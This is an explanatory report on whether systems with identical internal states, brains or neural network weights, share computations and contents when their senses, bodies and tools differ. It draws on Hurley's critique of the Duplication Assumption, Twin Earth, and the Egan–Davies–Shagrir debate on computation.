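# When Two Systems Share Internal States: Identical Brains or Weights with Different Senses, Bodies and Tools

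## What is held the same and what differs

Philosophers of mind and neural network researchers both ask what two systems have in common when their internal states match but their connections to the world differ. For example, two small robots might each have wheels, a camera and a steering motor, and run the same trained neural network, a program that turns the numbers from the camera into one number for the motor. In robot A, a positive number turns the wheels left. In robot B, the wires to the motor are crossed, so a positive number turns the wheels right. Each robot is in a corridor with a box on its right. Both cameras produce the same picture and both networks output +0.3, so robot A turns left and avoids the box, while robot B turns right and hits it.

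An engineer watching robot A might well say that it has decided to turn left. One reason to say the same of robot B is that everything that happened in A's network also happened in B's. One reason not to is that B turned right, and that number will always turn it right while its wires stay crossed. Many engineers would probably say that B was trying to go left and its wiring was at fault. That answer depends on a fact outside both networks, which is that somebody trained the network on A's wiring.

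The pair is invented, but robotics has similar cases. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled data from 22 kinds of robot and trained single networks to control several different arms. The output is a list of seven numbers for the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. The project did not align the robots' coordinate frames, and the numbers give a position on one robot and a speed on another. The same list therefore "may induce very different motions for different robots". *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024) describes a practical remedy, which is to swap the dimensions in each robot's data until they point the same way across robots.

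### The core and its mappings

Call the part that stays the same in such a comparison the core. It may be a brain, or a trained network together with the activity in it. An input mapping turns states of the world into signals to the core, and an output mapping turns the core's signals into movements or other effects. The effects change the world, and the changed world sends back new input. In symbols, with w for the world, s for the incoming signal, h for the state of the core and a for its output:

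s(t) = I(w(t))

h(t), a(t) = C(h(t−1), s(t))

w(t+1) = W(w(t), O(a(t)))

I and O are the input and output mappings, C is the rule that takes the core from one state to the next, and W is how the world responds. Duplicates are systems with matching cores but different mappings or surroundings. Robots A and B have the same I and C, and their output mappings differ only by a sign, so robot B's O gives the same result for a as robot A's O gives for −a.

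An output mapping includes both the wiring and the conventions that give a numerical command its physical meaning. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, lists these conventions as the frame of reference, the scale, the timing, and whether the number names a target or a change. If the tool's frame is rotated by 90 degrees, the same positive number specifies movement in a different direction. Different numbers can also specify the same movement. For a gripper at 0.10 metres, "go to 0.12" and "move by +0.02" are equivalent. These conventions need not appear anywhere in the network. For a language model that can call tools, the output mapping is the software that takes a written call to an email tool and either sends the email or only simulates sending it.

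The mapping between a brain and a body can account for much of the body's behavior, as *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) showed. The paper simulated the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, with connection strengths taken from its wiring diagram, and connected them to a simulated fly. A random, untrained mapping sent readings from 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A second network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's 42 leg actuators. The fly walked realistically.

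Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless. All the learning took place in the trained output network, and they think a randomly wired core would have worked as well, though this is inferred from the design rather than from a measured comparison. Whether the sphinx duplicates the worm's core also depends on where the core is taken to end. It does if the trained output network counts as part of the mapping, but not if that network counts as part of the core.

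### Weights, activations and three grades of matching

"The same network" can mean several things. A network's weights are the stored numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly each unit affects the others. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how the two work together in a language model. The model makes one pass through the same weights for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the residual stream and stores other lists, called keys and values, in a cache that later passes use. All these numbers are activations, and computing them does not change the weights. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, the pass for the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, and each link carries 128 numbers.

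Two systems can match in their weights only, in their activations at one moment, or in their activations from the time they start running until they stop. If the systems have a memory, a match at one moment has to include the memory, or they will diverge at the next step even if they receive the same input.

Two copies of one model normally share only their weights. Their inputs differ because their cameras are in different places or different people are typing to them. Engineers often make the inputs differ from the start, because a network that controls many bodies does better when it is told which one it is controlling. In *CHORUS* (2026), where one network controls every robot in a team, the prompt names the robot and its role. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) uses a single set of weights to control many combinations of robot arm and hand, takes a description of each robot's joints as input, and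 keeps a separate memory for each running environment. Even robots A and B, whose activations matched on the first picture, stop matching as soon as they move, because one camera now faces open floor and the other faces a box.

Matching the internal states of A and B over a whole history requires a special arrangement. B's wires stay crossed, but it now has a camera that flips the picture from left to right, and it is placed in the mirror image of A's corridor. The box is on B's left, the flipped picture shows it on the right, the network puts out +0.3, and B turns right, away from the box. B's movement is the mirror image of A's, so every later picture also matches A's. Identical weights, an identical starting memory and an identical series of inputs give an identical series of activations, leaving aside deliberate randomness and rounding errors. B gets along its corridor exactly as well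 as A does, so the crossed wires can't be said to make it perform worse.

It is disputed whether anything as intricate as a brain could keep its states through such a change. The philosopher Susan Hurley challenged the idea that internal states can stay fixed while surroundings and connections vary, which she called the Duplication Assumption. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) takes from research on embodied cognition the claim that "different bodies require different brains".

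Philosophers' thought experiments about duplicates differ in how much the duplicates share. Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, imagines an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by chance as he finishes a sentence. The copy matches him at that moment but has no history. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, the duplicates' histories of behaviour match as well. This difference matters if a state's meaning depends on its past. Neither case is much like two copies of a chatbot in separate conversations, which share their weights and little else. An argument about one of these cases needs further support before it applies to another.

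### What a state is, and what it is about

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries a meaning, from its content, what the state represents or is about. If the number +0.3 in the robots' networks stands for a left turn, the number is the vehicle and the left turn is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find the two conflated in research on the insides of neural networks, where "feature" sometimes means a direction in a network's activations and sometimes the thing in the input that the direction tracks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In this report, "feature" means the direction or unit inside the network, and the bridge is the feature's content.

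Matching cores have matching vehicles by definition. Whether the contents match depends on what gives a vehicle its content, and Williams and colleagues mention several candidates: its relation to inputs from the environment, to behaviour, to the examples used in training, or to other vehicles in the same system. These candidates give different answers for robot B, which has crossed wires and an ordinary camera. If relations to other vehicles determine content, +0.3 has the same content in B as in A. If training determines it, +0.3 means "left" in both robots, and B's right turn is an error. If behaviour determines it, +0.3 means "right" in B. Inspecting the two networks could not show which answer is correct, because the networks are identical.

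The idea behind the dispute is supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. A coin's mass supervenes on its physical makeup, but its status as legal tender does not, because a forger's perfect copy would have the same mass without being money. In duplicates, content is narrow if it supervenes on the core. A candidate in the robots is "steer away from the side where the signal is busy", where the network's own input units, rather than directions in the corridor, define the sides. Content is wide if it also depends on surroundings or history. "Turn left, away from that box" is wide if it requires a real left and a real box.

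Internalists about a property think the core alone fixes it, while externalists think something further is needed. An internalist about content holds that +0.3 has the same content in both robots, and an externalist holds that it may differ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, externalism about content is the more popular position, and the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which the duplicates' word "water" refers to different liquids, did much to make it popular.

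"Internalist" and "externalist" each need to be tied to a property, because a person can be an externalist about content and an internalist about experience. Writers also differ over how much internalism claims. Ludwig defines it as only the denial of externalism, and points out that this denial does not even imply that a duplicate would have thoughts. It rules out a role for relations to other things, but leaves open whether physical make-up determines what someone thinks. The conclusion that duplicates think alike requires the further claim that it does. Comparisons of duplicates need this stronger claim, that thought supervenes on the core.

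### Five questions

When two people say "rain", they make separate noises but use the same word. Each noise is an occurrence, with its own place and time, while the word is a type. Duplicates likewise never share an occurrence of an internal state, with one partial exception: a chip serving many conversations at once can use a single stored set of weights for several systems, though each conversation still has its own activations. Asking whether duplicates share internal states therefore means asking which types their states have in common.

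Ludwig says two thoughts are of the same type only if they have the same content and the same psychological mode, such as belief or desire. By that standard, his duplicate could not share all his thoughts on any theory, internalist or externalist, because when each thinks about himself in the same words, their thoughts are about different people. The argument is over how much more their thoughts differ.

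The sentence "It has decided to turn left" combines several types of claim. When comparing two systems, we can ask separately whether they have the same core states, perform the same computation, have states about the same things, have the same kinds of mental state, and have the same experiences. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next.

Suppose the core states do match, and the network steers by a lamp instead of a box. A's and B's networks map the same input numbers to the same output numbers, but the robots follow opposite rules from the lamp's position to their heading, since A drives towards the lamp and B away from it. Philosophers disagree on whether this outer rule is part of what a system computes, so matching states do not by themselves guarantee matching computations. The same computation can also have different contents. A routine that adds two numbers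 does the same sum whether they are prices in a shop's till or distances in a car's navigation system.

States with the same content can also be of different kinds. Williams and colleagues give the example of believing that a house is on fire and intending that it be on fire, which are very different states that share a proposition. Similarly, if robot B's output wire ran to a display instead of a motor, +0.3 might stand for a left turn in both systems but work as a command in A and a forecast in B, and "decided" would then fit at most one of them.

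Whether a system has experiences is a separate question from whether it has beliefs or desires. Philosophers use "phenomenal character" for what it is like to be in a state, such as the way a toothache feels. Beckmann and Butlin cite a number of arguments that language models have beliefs, desires or something close to them, and one can accept all of these and still hold that there is nothing it is like to be a language model. A difference in what two systems think about also doesn't settle whether their experiences differ. The inhabitants of Earth and Twin Earth think about different liquids, and many people who grant this would still expect the liquids to taste the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, some philosophers, including Michael Tye, extend externalism to how things seem.

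## Whether the inside can stay the same when the connections change

Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, pointed out that arguments for and against externalism about content typically assume that two people could have identical brains. In the Twin Earth case, one side holds that two such people are thinking about different liquids, and the other holds that their thoughts are the same, but neither asks whether their brains could be identical. Hurley's book *Consciousness in Action*, from the same year, argues that the assumption does not hold in general. The philosopher John O'Regan goes through the book's thought experiments one by one in his doctoral thesis.

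### Why action makes copying harder

Internalists and externalists about content both accept the Duplication Assumption, the assumption that the same internal physical states can, in general, occur in radically different surroundings. If internalism is true, copying a person's internal physical states into a very different world would also copy her thoughts. Externalists reject that conclusion, but their examples also depend on copied states.

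Hurley objects that a creature's outputs change its inputs. Some of this feedback stays inside the body. Signals from the muscles and joints carry the position of the limbs (proprioception), and the brain uses copies of its own motor commands to predict what it will sense next. Such a copy may explain why a person with a paralysed eye perceives movement, a case that *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* takes from her book. The rest of the feedback passes through the world, as when someone watches her own hand reach for a cup. A change in the world or in the mapping alters this outer feedback, and therefore the next input and the state of the core.

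Hurley thinks philosophers overlook this because the people in their examples are "toy" agents, frozen at an instant. She claims that nobody is entitled to assume a match in advance and that each case needs checking, not that duplicates are always impossible. Water and its Twin Earth counterpart, for example, look and pour alike, so exchanging them leaves the feedback unchanged (O'Regan sets aside the fact that the human body is mostly water).

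One famous case fails the check. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who relies on a notebook instead of his memory and has written in it that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Twin Otto is supposed to be identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he has 51st Street in his notebook because he once wrote it down by mistake. O'Regan objects that writing a different number takes different hand movements, and that reading it back puts a different pattern of light on the retina, so the two men can't have matched all along. The example would work if somebody else had altered the notebook while Twin Otto was asleep, because he and Otto would then match until he next looked up the address.

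### Swapped colours and mirror worlds

Some changes are easy to cancel. On Hurley's Inverted Earth, everything that is green on Earth is red, and vice versa. Different light reaches the eyes of someone living there, so her brain states differ from those of her twin on Earth. If she wears goggles that swap the two colours back, her eyes receive the same light as her twin's, and their brains can match. The same goggles work whether she stands still or picks a leaf.

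Left and right are harder, because seeing where a thing is has more to do with moving towards it. Hurley imagines a cyclist called Seymour on Earth and a Twin Seymour on a mirror image of Earth. (The mathematician Seymour Papert had learned to ride a bicycle in real goggles that reversed left and right.) If Twin Seymour wears reversing goggles, the two brains can match as long as both men stand still. Suppose Seymour then reaches with his right hand for a ball on his right. Twin Seymour's ball appears to be on his right but is on his left, so the same command would send his right arm away from it. A device has to redirect the command to his left arm. The signals about the arm's position then come from the wrong side of his body, so another device has to switch those as well.

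These devices sit under the skin, so the two men no longer match from the skin inwards, and at best their central nervous systems match. Even that match fails if both men take off their goggles, because only Twin Seymour's have reversing lenses. Hurley avoids this by supposing that the lenses are implanted where Twin Seymour can't remove them. With these changes, she accepts that the two nervous systems can match while both men ride about.

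An invented example shows the same thing in numbers. A robot tries to stay on a line painted on the floor. Its position is x, measured in metres from the line and positive to the right. Its sensor gives the signal s = c·x, its network answers with the command u = −k·s, and the command moves the robot to x′ = x + b·u. The core is the rule that turns s into u, with c as the input mapping and b as the output mapping. The next signal is then

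s′ = c·x′ = c·x + c·b·u = s − bck·s = (1 − bck)·s

Let k be 0.5 and the first signal 1. With b = c = 1, the signals are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the robot approaches the line. Flipping both the sensor and the motor makes b = c = −1. The product bc is still 1, so the signals are the same, although the robot now starts to the left of the line and approaches it from there. Flipping only one of them makes bc = −1. The signals become 1, 1.5, 2.25, and the robot moves farther from the line.

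Hurley is right about the single flip. The first signal is the same in every version, so a snapshot at that point would show no difference, but changing one connection gives the core a different history from the next step onwards. The double flip counts against any claim that a core can't keep its history when its mappings change. The changes don't have to be mirror reversals either. The signals also stay the same if the sensor is half as sensitive, the motor is twice as strong (c = 0.5, b = 2) and the robot starts two metres from the line instead of one.

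A general condition covers these cases. Let T be a rule that pairs each state w of the first world with a state T(w) of the second, and let I′, O′ and W′ be the second system's input mapping, output mapping and world. If the cores and their memories start out the same and the worlds start in paired states, the cores will stay the same as long as

I′(T(w)) = I(w)

W′(T(w), O′(a)) = T(W(w, O(a)))

The first line requires paired states of the two worlds to produce the same signal. The second requires that the same command, applied to paired states, produces states that are also paired. At each step, the cores then receive the same signal and give the same command, which leaves the worlds paired for the next step. For the robot with both connections flipped, T reverses the sign of x.

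### Stretched worlds and lost information

Hurley's hardest cases are her El Greco worlds, which recall the painter's elongated figures. At one moment, everything on a copy of Earth becomes twice as tall, including people's bodies but not their central nervous systems. The stretch happens only once, so an object keeps its new shape when somebody later turns it on its side.

Dom, on Earth, looks at red dots at one, three and eight times the height of his eyes. Twin Dom, in the stretched world, looks at their counterparts from the same horizontal distance. The lowest dot is at eye level for both men. O'Regan reports that Twin Dom has to look up more steeply than Dom to see the other two, by roughly 100% for the middle dot and 70% for the top one. A distance of fourteen times Dom's eye height gives about these figures, with the angle increasing from 8 to 16 degrees for the middle dot and from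 27 to 45 degrees for the top one. Goggles that tilted everything by a fixed proportion would therefore not be enough, because the correction has to vary with the height of the dot. It also has to agree with corrections to Twin Dom's reaching and to his sense of where his arm is.

The problem gets worse when the two men tip things over. Suppose Dom has a block 2 metres wide and 2 metres tall, and a slab 4 metres wide and 1 metre tall. In the stretched world, the block is 2 metres wide and 4 tall, and the slab is 4 wide and 2 tall. Both men now tip their blocks onto one side. Dom's block still measures 2 by 2, but Twin Dom's is now 4 wide and 2 tall, the same as his slab. To give Twin Dom's brain the signals that Dom's receives, a device has to make one of these two identical shapes look square and the other look long and flat. The light reaching his eyes doesn't distinguish them, so the device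 has to keep a record of what has been tipped over since the stretch.

If a scientist builds the memory into Twin Dom's nervous system, that system no longer matches Dom's. The scientist could keep the nervous systems matched by putting the memory in Twin Dom's elbow, but Hurley thinks the match would then be of little interest. In her view, processes are central to a mind because of what they do, and a network that tracks objects and corrects perception does the same thing in an elbow as in a skull. A defender of duplication could also draw the boundary around only the part of the brain that still matches. Hurley replies that the only reason to single out that part would be that it matches, and that in some cases there might be no such part.

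The argument is weaker against someone who has independent reasons to care about the nervous system. The device in the elbow gives that person the physical duplicate they asked for. Hurley has shown how much machinery the duplicate needs and given a reason to count that machinery as part of the mind, but she has not shown that the nervous systems differ. The disagreement is about where the core ends, as it was with the trained network that connected the worm's neurons to the simulated fly.

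The one-off stretch causes much of this trouble. Chalmers (2014) considers a world where everything has always been stretched in one direction, so that whatever looks square is really a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. He argues, with qualifications, that such an illusion is impossible, because space is whatever plays a certain functional role. A lasting stretch in a fixed direction would also be simpler to correct for, since each object's present shape and position would determine its counterpart on Earth.

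Other changes destroy information. Hurley compares them to a search-and-replace mistake. Someone who changes every "red" in a document to "green" can't undo it by changing every "green" to "red", because that would also change the words that were "green" originally. Similarly, if everything red on Earth is green on a twin planet and everything green stays green, no goggles can recover the difference between the two colours. The colour goggles on Inverted Earth worked only because the swap was symmetrical.

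The philosopher Erik Myin has extended the argument to lightness, where he thinks the Duplication Assumption makes even less sense than in some of the spatial cases. His reason is partly that black and white are physically asymmetrical. A white surface reflects most light and a black surface reflects little, so the light reaching the eye depends on the lighting as well as the surface. Suppose white reflects 90% and black 10%. A white wall under 100 units of light and a black wall under 900 both send 90 units to the eye. On a planet with black and white exchanged, goggles would have to turn the white wall's 90 into 10 and the black wall's 90 into 810, which they could not do without some way of measuring the lighting. Myin also extends the argument to hue, so Hurley's easy example may be harder than it looks.

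### Where the carrier of a state ends

Hurley agrees with the view she attacks that whatever carries a thought on a particular occasion, its "vehicle", ought to be something that could occur again elsewhere. She concludes that if a brain state can't occur in a new setting unless something outside the brain comes with it, the brain state was only part of the vehicle. O'Regan quotes this principle as "if not duplicable, then not the whole vehicle" and takes it to mean that the vehicle of Otto's belief about the museum includes his notebook.

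This is vehicle externalism, the view that the carrier of a mental state can include parts of the body or its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* notes that this view is commonly called the extended mind, and distinguishes it from externalism about content. One could accept either without the other. In *Varieties of Externalism*, Hurley (2010) separates the two by what they explain. Externalism about content explains why a belief is about water and not something else, while vehicle externalism concerns the processes that enable someone to have that belief at a given moment. O'Regan illustrates the difference with a written sentence. The history of English helps explain why "the cat is on the mat" means what it does, but the vehicle of the sentence on a particular page is the ink.

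Hurley's 1998 article uses a thought experiment to explore a related question, whether a thinker needs sentence-like structures in the head. Mycroft and Marlowe both talk, read and argue logically. Mycroft's brain contains such structures, but a Martian philosopher programmed it and then abandoned him, and he does most of his thinking in an armchair. Marlowe has a neural network without such structures. A linguistic upbringing trained it, and his dealings with the world and other speakers keep tuning it. Hurley concludes that Marlowe has the better claim to be a real thinker, and that if either of them is only mimicking thought, it is Mycroft.

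The two are not duplicates, since their insides differ, and they do not establish vehicle externalism. Marlowe's upbringing explains why he can think certain kinds of thought at all, but Hurley says explicitly that adding such a history to an inner process does not make a vehicle that is partly outside. The pair does support the view that whether a system counts as having thoughts can depend on its training and its continuing contact with the world. The article leaves open whether vehicles ever extend into the world, but it rejects the argument that they can't because people think about absent things. Pen and paper may be part of the vehicle when someone does geometry with a diagram, even though they are not when someone does the same geometry in her imagination.

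The weak step in the argument for vehicle externalism is inferring that a mental state contains something because it needs it. A brain state may depend on a certain environment without including it, just as a fire needs oxygen from a room but the room isn't part of the fire. O'Regan reads Hurley's vehicles as things that make mental states possible, which would leave the states inside the head. Ned Block and others raise a similar objection to Hurley's claims about experience.

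### The brain in a vat

The difficulties Hurley raises arise over time, so they don't affect duplicates that match only for a moment. Ludwig's chance copy of himself needs no reversing devices, because the two don't have to stay in step after that moment. A momentary match may be enough for an argument about what two people are thinking at an instant, but it is not enough for an argument about catching a ball, which takes time.

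A defender of duplication can also keep the two brains matched by imagining that a scientist disconnects Twin Dom's brain from the stretched world altogether, rather than correcting the light that reaches his eyes. A computer would read his brain's commands, work out what Dom's senses would deliver on Earth in response, and send exactly those signals. This is the brain in a vat, a thought experiment that philosophers more often use to ask how anyone knows that the world is real. The stretched objects would no longer disrupt the match, because none of the signals would come from them.

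Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, ask what such a vat would have to do. Just keeping the brain alive would be demanding. The brain has about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of the energy the body gets from consuming oxygen. Local blood flow rises and falls with nerve cell activity, and the brain controls its own sugar supply partly through hormones from the adrenal glands. The vat would have to respond to needs that change from moment to moment with the brain's activity, and the brain would have to regulate the vat.

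The right signals would be just as hard to supply. The equipment would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve, updating the picture in step with the brain's commands to move the eyes. It would also have to do the work of the muscles, which do more than carry out commands. Cosmelli and Thompson cite researchers who modelled the feeding system of *Aplysia*, a sea slug, and concluded that the computing ability of the muscles and other peripheral parts rivals that of the nervous system controlling them. It is hard to imagine a supercomputer doing all this by sending electrical pulses. Cosmelli and Thompson therefore propose that any vat that worked would be a substitute body, which regulates the brain, responds to it and interacts with an outside world.

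They present this as a null hypothesis, to be held until someone refutes it, so it doesn't prove that a simpler vat is impossible. They use it to argue that experience depends on a whole living system. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011) repeats the claim. If a substitute body could do everything the brain requires, the same brain states could still occur with different equipment around them, which is all that a comparison of duplicates needs. But the proposal casts doubt on whether a brain's states could continue with no body at all, or with just any body.

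### Running the same network twice

A computer program is much easier to copy than a brain. An engineer can save a network's weights and memory, record every input during a run, and give them all to a second copy. The two copies then go through the same series of activations, as robots A and B do in their mirror-image corridors, but here the worlds around them need not correspond. The core's next state depends only on its last state and the incoming signal, so as long as the recording supplies the signals, where the output goes does not affect the core.

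Two line-following robots can have the same weights and the same history of activations while one approaches the line and the other moves away from it. The first robot has ordinary connections and starts 1 metre from the line. Its network receives the signals 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and gives the commands −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, which move the robot to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres from the line. The second robot also starts at 1 metre and has an identical network, but its motor is reversed and its sensor is unplugged. Its network receives a recording of the first robot's signals and gives the same commands, which move the robot to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 metres. With the sensor plugged in, its signals would have been 1, 1.5 and 2.25.

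This works only if the network is deterministic, so that the same state and input always lead to the same result. If a program makes random choices, the engineer has to record those too. Rounding can also cause differences. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A chip that splits a long sum among many processors may not always add the parts in the same order. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words a language model produces, and everything after that word may differ. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition.

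Nobody can treat a brain this way, because it can't be returned to a saved starting state and its connections change as it runs. Cosmelli and Thompson also stress that much of its activity arises spontaneously. If a brain received a recording of yesterday's signals, it would soon send its eyes a different command than it did yesterday, and the recorded picture would no longer match the movement.

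Hurley could fairly object that the robot in the replay is another toy agent, because its movements have no effect on what it receives. If somebody put a box in its way, its signals would stay the same. The replay proves that one history of activation can go with two different output mappings, but it does not produce two robots that both steer by what they sense. For that, the sensors have to stay connected and the two worlds have to stay paired as the general condition requires.

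A language model's runs are especially easy to record because its input is text. The model also takes in each word it produces before producing the next, so an exact replay has to supply the recorded words instead of letting the copy generate new ones. Tool results also reach the model as text, so a copy that receives the same text goes through the same states whether the tool was real or simulated.

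## Whether the two systems perform the same computation

Some philosophers deny that two copies of a network must perform the same computation whenever they go through the same activations. In one of their main examples, from 1991, Martin Davies imagined a component of the visual system, the "visex", that computes depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. In some other creature, a physically identical component, the "audex", belongs to the hearing system and computes properties of sounds. If a surgeon put an audex where a visex normally goes, it would compute depth.

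The visex and the audex are duplicates, but the core in this case is only a small piece of a brain, and the rest of the brain counts as surroundings. Davies thought they perform different computations, while the philosopher Frances Egan thinks they are the same computational mechanism in two places.

### Egan's case for form alone

Treating a physical system as a computer requires grouping its physical states into symbols, for example by counting any voltage above a threshold as 1 and any voltage below it as 0. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, calls the grouping rule a realization function. If two systems are physically identical, any grouping that works for one also works for the other, so there could be no grounds for finding a symbol in one and not in its twin. She concludes that physical duplicates are always computational duplicates. Swapping a visex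 and an audex would not discernibly change either creature's behavior or internal processes.

The swap can't settle the argument, though, because Davies's description of the case already allows for it. Interchangeable parts can do different jobs, as when the same model of motor drives a fan in one machine and a pump in another. Egan needs a reason to leave a part's job out of the description of its computation.

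Her reason comes from how scientists describe such components. David Marr's theory of vision includes a filter that processes the image on the retina, and Marr's official description of it is a formula:

∇²G * I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point, G is a bell-shaped curve that blurs the image, ∇² measures how quickly the slope of the intensity is changing, and * means applying the filter across the whole image. Along a single row of points, and without the blurring, the filter adds the values of each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. If the row is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the results for the four inner points are 0, 40, −40, 0. The sign changes between the third and fourth points, where the brightness jumps, and such a jump is often the edge of an object.

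The six numbers could instead be the loudness of a sound at six successive moments. The arithmetic would be the same, and the change of sign would mark when the sound got louder. Egan says in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, in a world where light behaved differently, or in a brain in a vat.

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. The filter's mathematical content is the numbers that go into the function and come out of it. Its cognitive content is what those numbers stand for in the task that a scientist wants to explain, such as light intensities and edges. Her second example comes from a theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie in relation to his home port can find his course by the same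 subtraction. The mathematical content is the same in both cases, but the cognitive content differs because the numbers stand for the positions of a hand and its target in one case and of a ship and the treasure in the other.

Egan treats mathematical content as part of the computational theory and cognitive content as a "gloss" that people add to explain how the mathematics helps an organism see or reach. Her example is an invented mechanism, Visua, which computes depth on Earth and has states that vary with the edges of objects. A physical duplicate, Twin Visua, is on a planet where light behaves so differently that the same states vary with shadows instead. Tracking shadows helps creatures there see their surroundings, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism. Egan holds that the two mechanisms compute the same functions by the same steps.

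In her story, an editor wants to sell one textbook about this mechanism on both planets. The author can't write that it represents edges or shadows, and has to invent "edgedows", a property that covers both. The book sells badly on Earth because readers there wanted to know how they see edges. For Egan, this shows that which cognitive content we choose depends on the readers' questions, while the mathematics stays the same for everyone.

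The same mechanism could also be useless, for example if light travelled along bent paths. The component that computes depth from differences between the two eyes' images would produce the same numbers from the same inputs, but the numbers would no longer be depths. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, concludes that the component would still be performing its old computation, though it would not be helping anyone to see. By her standard, robots A and B likewise perform the same computation whichever way their wires run, because the function only maps camera numbers to a motor number.

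### Whether the task belongs to the computation

According to Shagrir and Egan, Davies holds that a theory of the visex is about visexes as parts of visual systems. That theory explains how an animal gets depth from two images, while a theory of the audex explains something else. If the theories classify their states by what those states represent, a visex state and the matching audex state belong to different computational types.

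Tyler Burge had argued for a similar conclusion in 1986 from Marr's work. To match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's, Marr assumed that depth mostly varies smoothly across a scene, which is true because matter holds together in objects with fairly smooth surfaces. Burge imagined a world of spiky things where this assumption was false but different laws of optics brought the same patterns to the eyes. He thought the visual system would perform a different computation there. Egan replies that Marr used facts about surfaces to discover what the visual system computes, and that a fact can help someone identify a mechanism without being part of what makes it that mechanism. She says much the same about neuroscience in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, where she agrees that researchers have to look for signals that go with a stimulus or behaviour to find the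 vehicles in a brain.

Christopher Peacocke's objection to Egan's side is harder to dismiss. Psychologists want to explain how someone comes to see that a wall is near, and a theory that mentions only formal states seems to explain only further formal states. Egan answers that the formal theory explains the seeing once someone adds which features of the normal environment the states vary with. Peacocke can reply that these added facts are what explain the seeing. But the two sides now agree on what happens inside and outside the component, and that an explanation of seeing needs both. They disagree about which of these facts the word "computation" covers.

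### A circuit that adds or doesn't

Egan and Davies also agree that the visex and the audex have the same formal structure. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), thinks this could be false. He accepts Egan's view that a computation is a formal structure, but argues that a single physical system can have several formal structures.

His example is a small electronic circuit with two gates that receive the same two input voltages. Each input and each gate's output is low (0 to 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (5 to 10). The order of the inputs makes no difference.

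| Inputs | Left gate | Right gate |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low |
| low, middle | middle | middle |
| low, high | middle | high |
| middle, middle | middle | middle |
| middle, high | middle | high |
| high, high | high | middle |

If voltages under 5 volts count as 0 and voltages over 5 volts count as 1, the left gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it an AND gate. The right gate gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, which makes it an XOR ("exclusive or") gate. Together, their outputs give the sum of the inputs as a two-digit binary number: 0 + 0 gives 00, 0 + 1 gives 01, and 1 + 1 gives 10 (two in binary).

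Now suppose the dividing line is at 2.5 volts. Only the low band counts as 0, and each gate gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both are now OR gates, and the circuit doesn't add. It could instead ring alarm bells in two rooms at once when either of two smoke detectors goes off.

If the inputs are 3 volts and 7 volts, the left gate's output is in the middle band and the right gate's is high. Someone using the circuit as an adder has computed 0 + 1 = 1, while someone using it for the alarm has two active detectors and two ringing bells. The voltages are identical in both cases, and would stay identical through any series of inputs the two users shared.

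Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy, meaning that the physical facts about a system leave open which of several computations it performs. John Searle had claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program. Shagrir relies only on the weaker claim that some systems, such as his circuit, have more than one formal structure.

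His argument has four steps. The first is that a brain, like the circuit, may have several formal structures at once. The more parts a system has, the more ways there are to group their states.

The second step is that scientists who say what a system computes count only the structure that underlies the task they are studying. Suppose Mary and Paul compute depth in the same way, but one of Mary's neurons has a third stable level of activity, which gives her visex some structure that Paul's lacks. A vision scientist would still give them the same computational description. If the description had to include every structure in a brain, small physical differences might leave no two people with the same description, and a general theory of vision would be impossible.

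The third step is therefore that something besides the structures must determine which one counts. The last step is that the content of the system's states determines it. Shagrir argues for this by elimination. The system's physical properties can't determine which structure counts, because they support all of them equally. The construction of the sense organs can't either, because a replacement eye that worked on different principles but sent the same signals would leave the computation unchanged. Incoming light and outgoing movements don't help, because they vary continuously, like the voltages, and people can divide them up in more than one way. That leaves the things in the world, or in conscious experience, that the states correspond to, which are what people usually mean by content.

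On Shagrir's account, what a system's states represent affects its computation only through how the represented things fall into classes. If a neuron's signal stays below 5 millivolts for green things and rises above 5 for red things, the dividing line belongs at 5. It would belong there too if the two classes were round things and rectangular things. Shagrir therefore rejects Burge's and Davies's claim that every change in what the states represent changes the computation.

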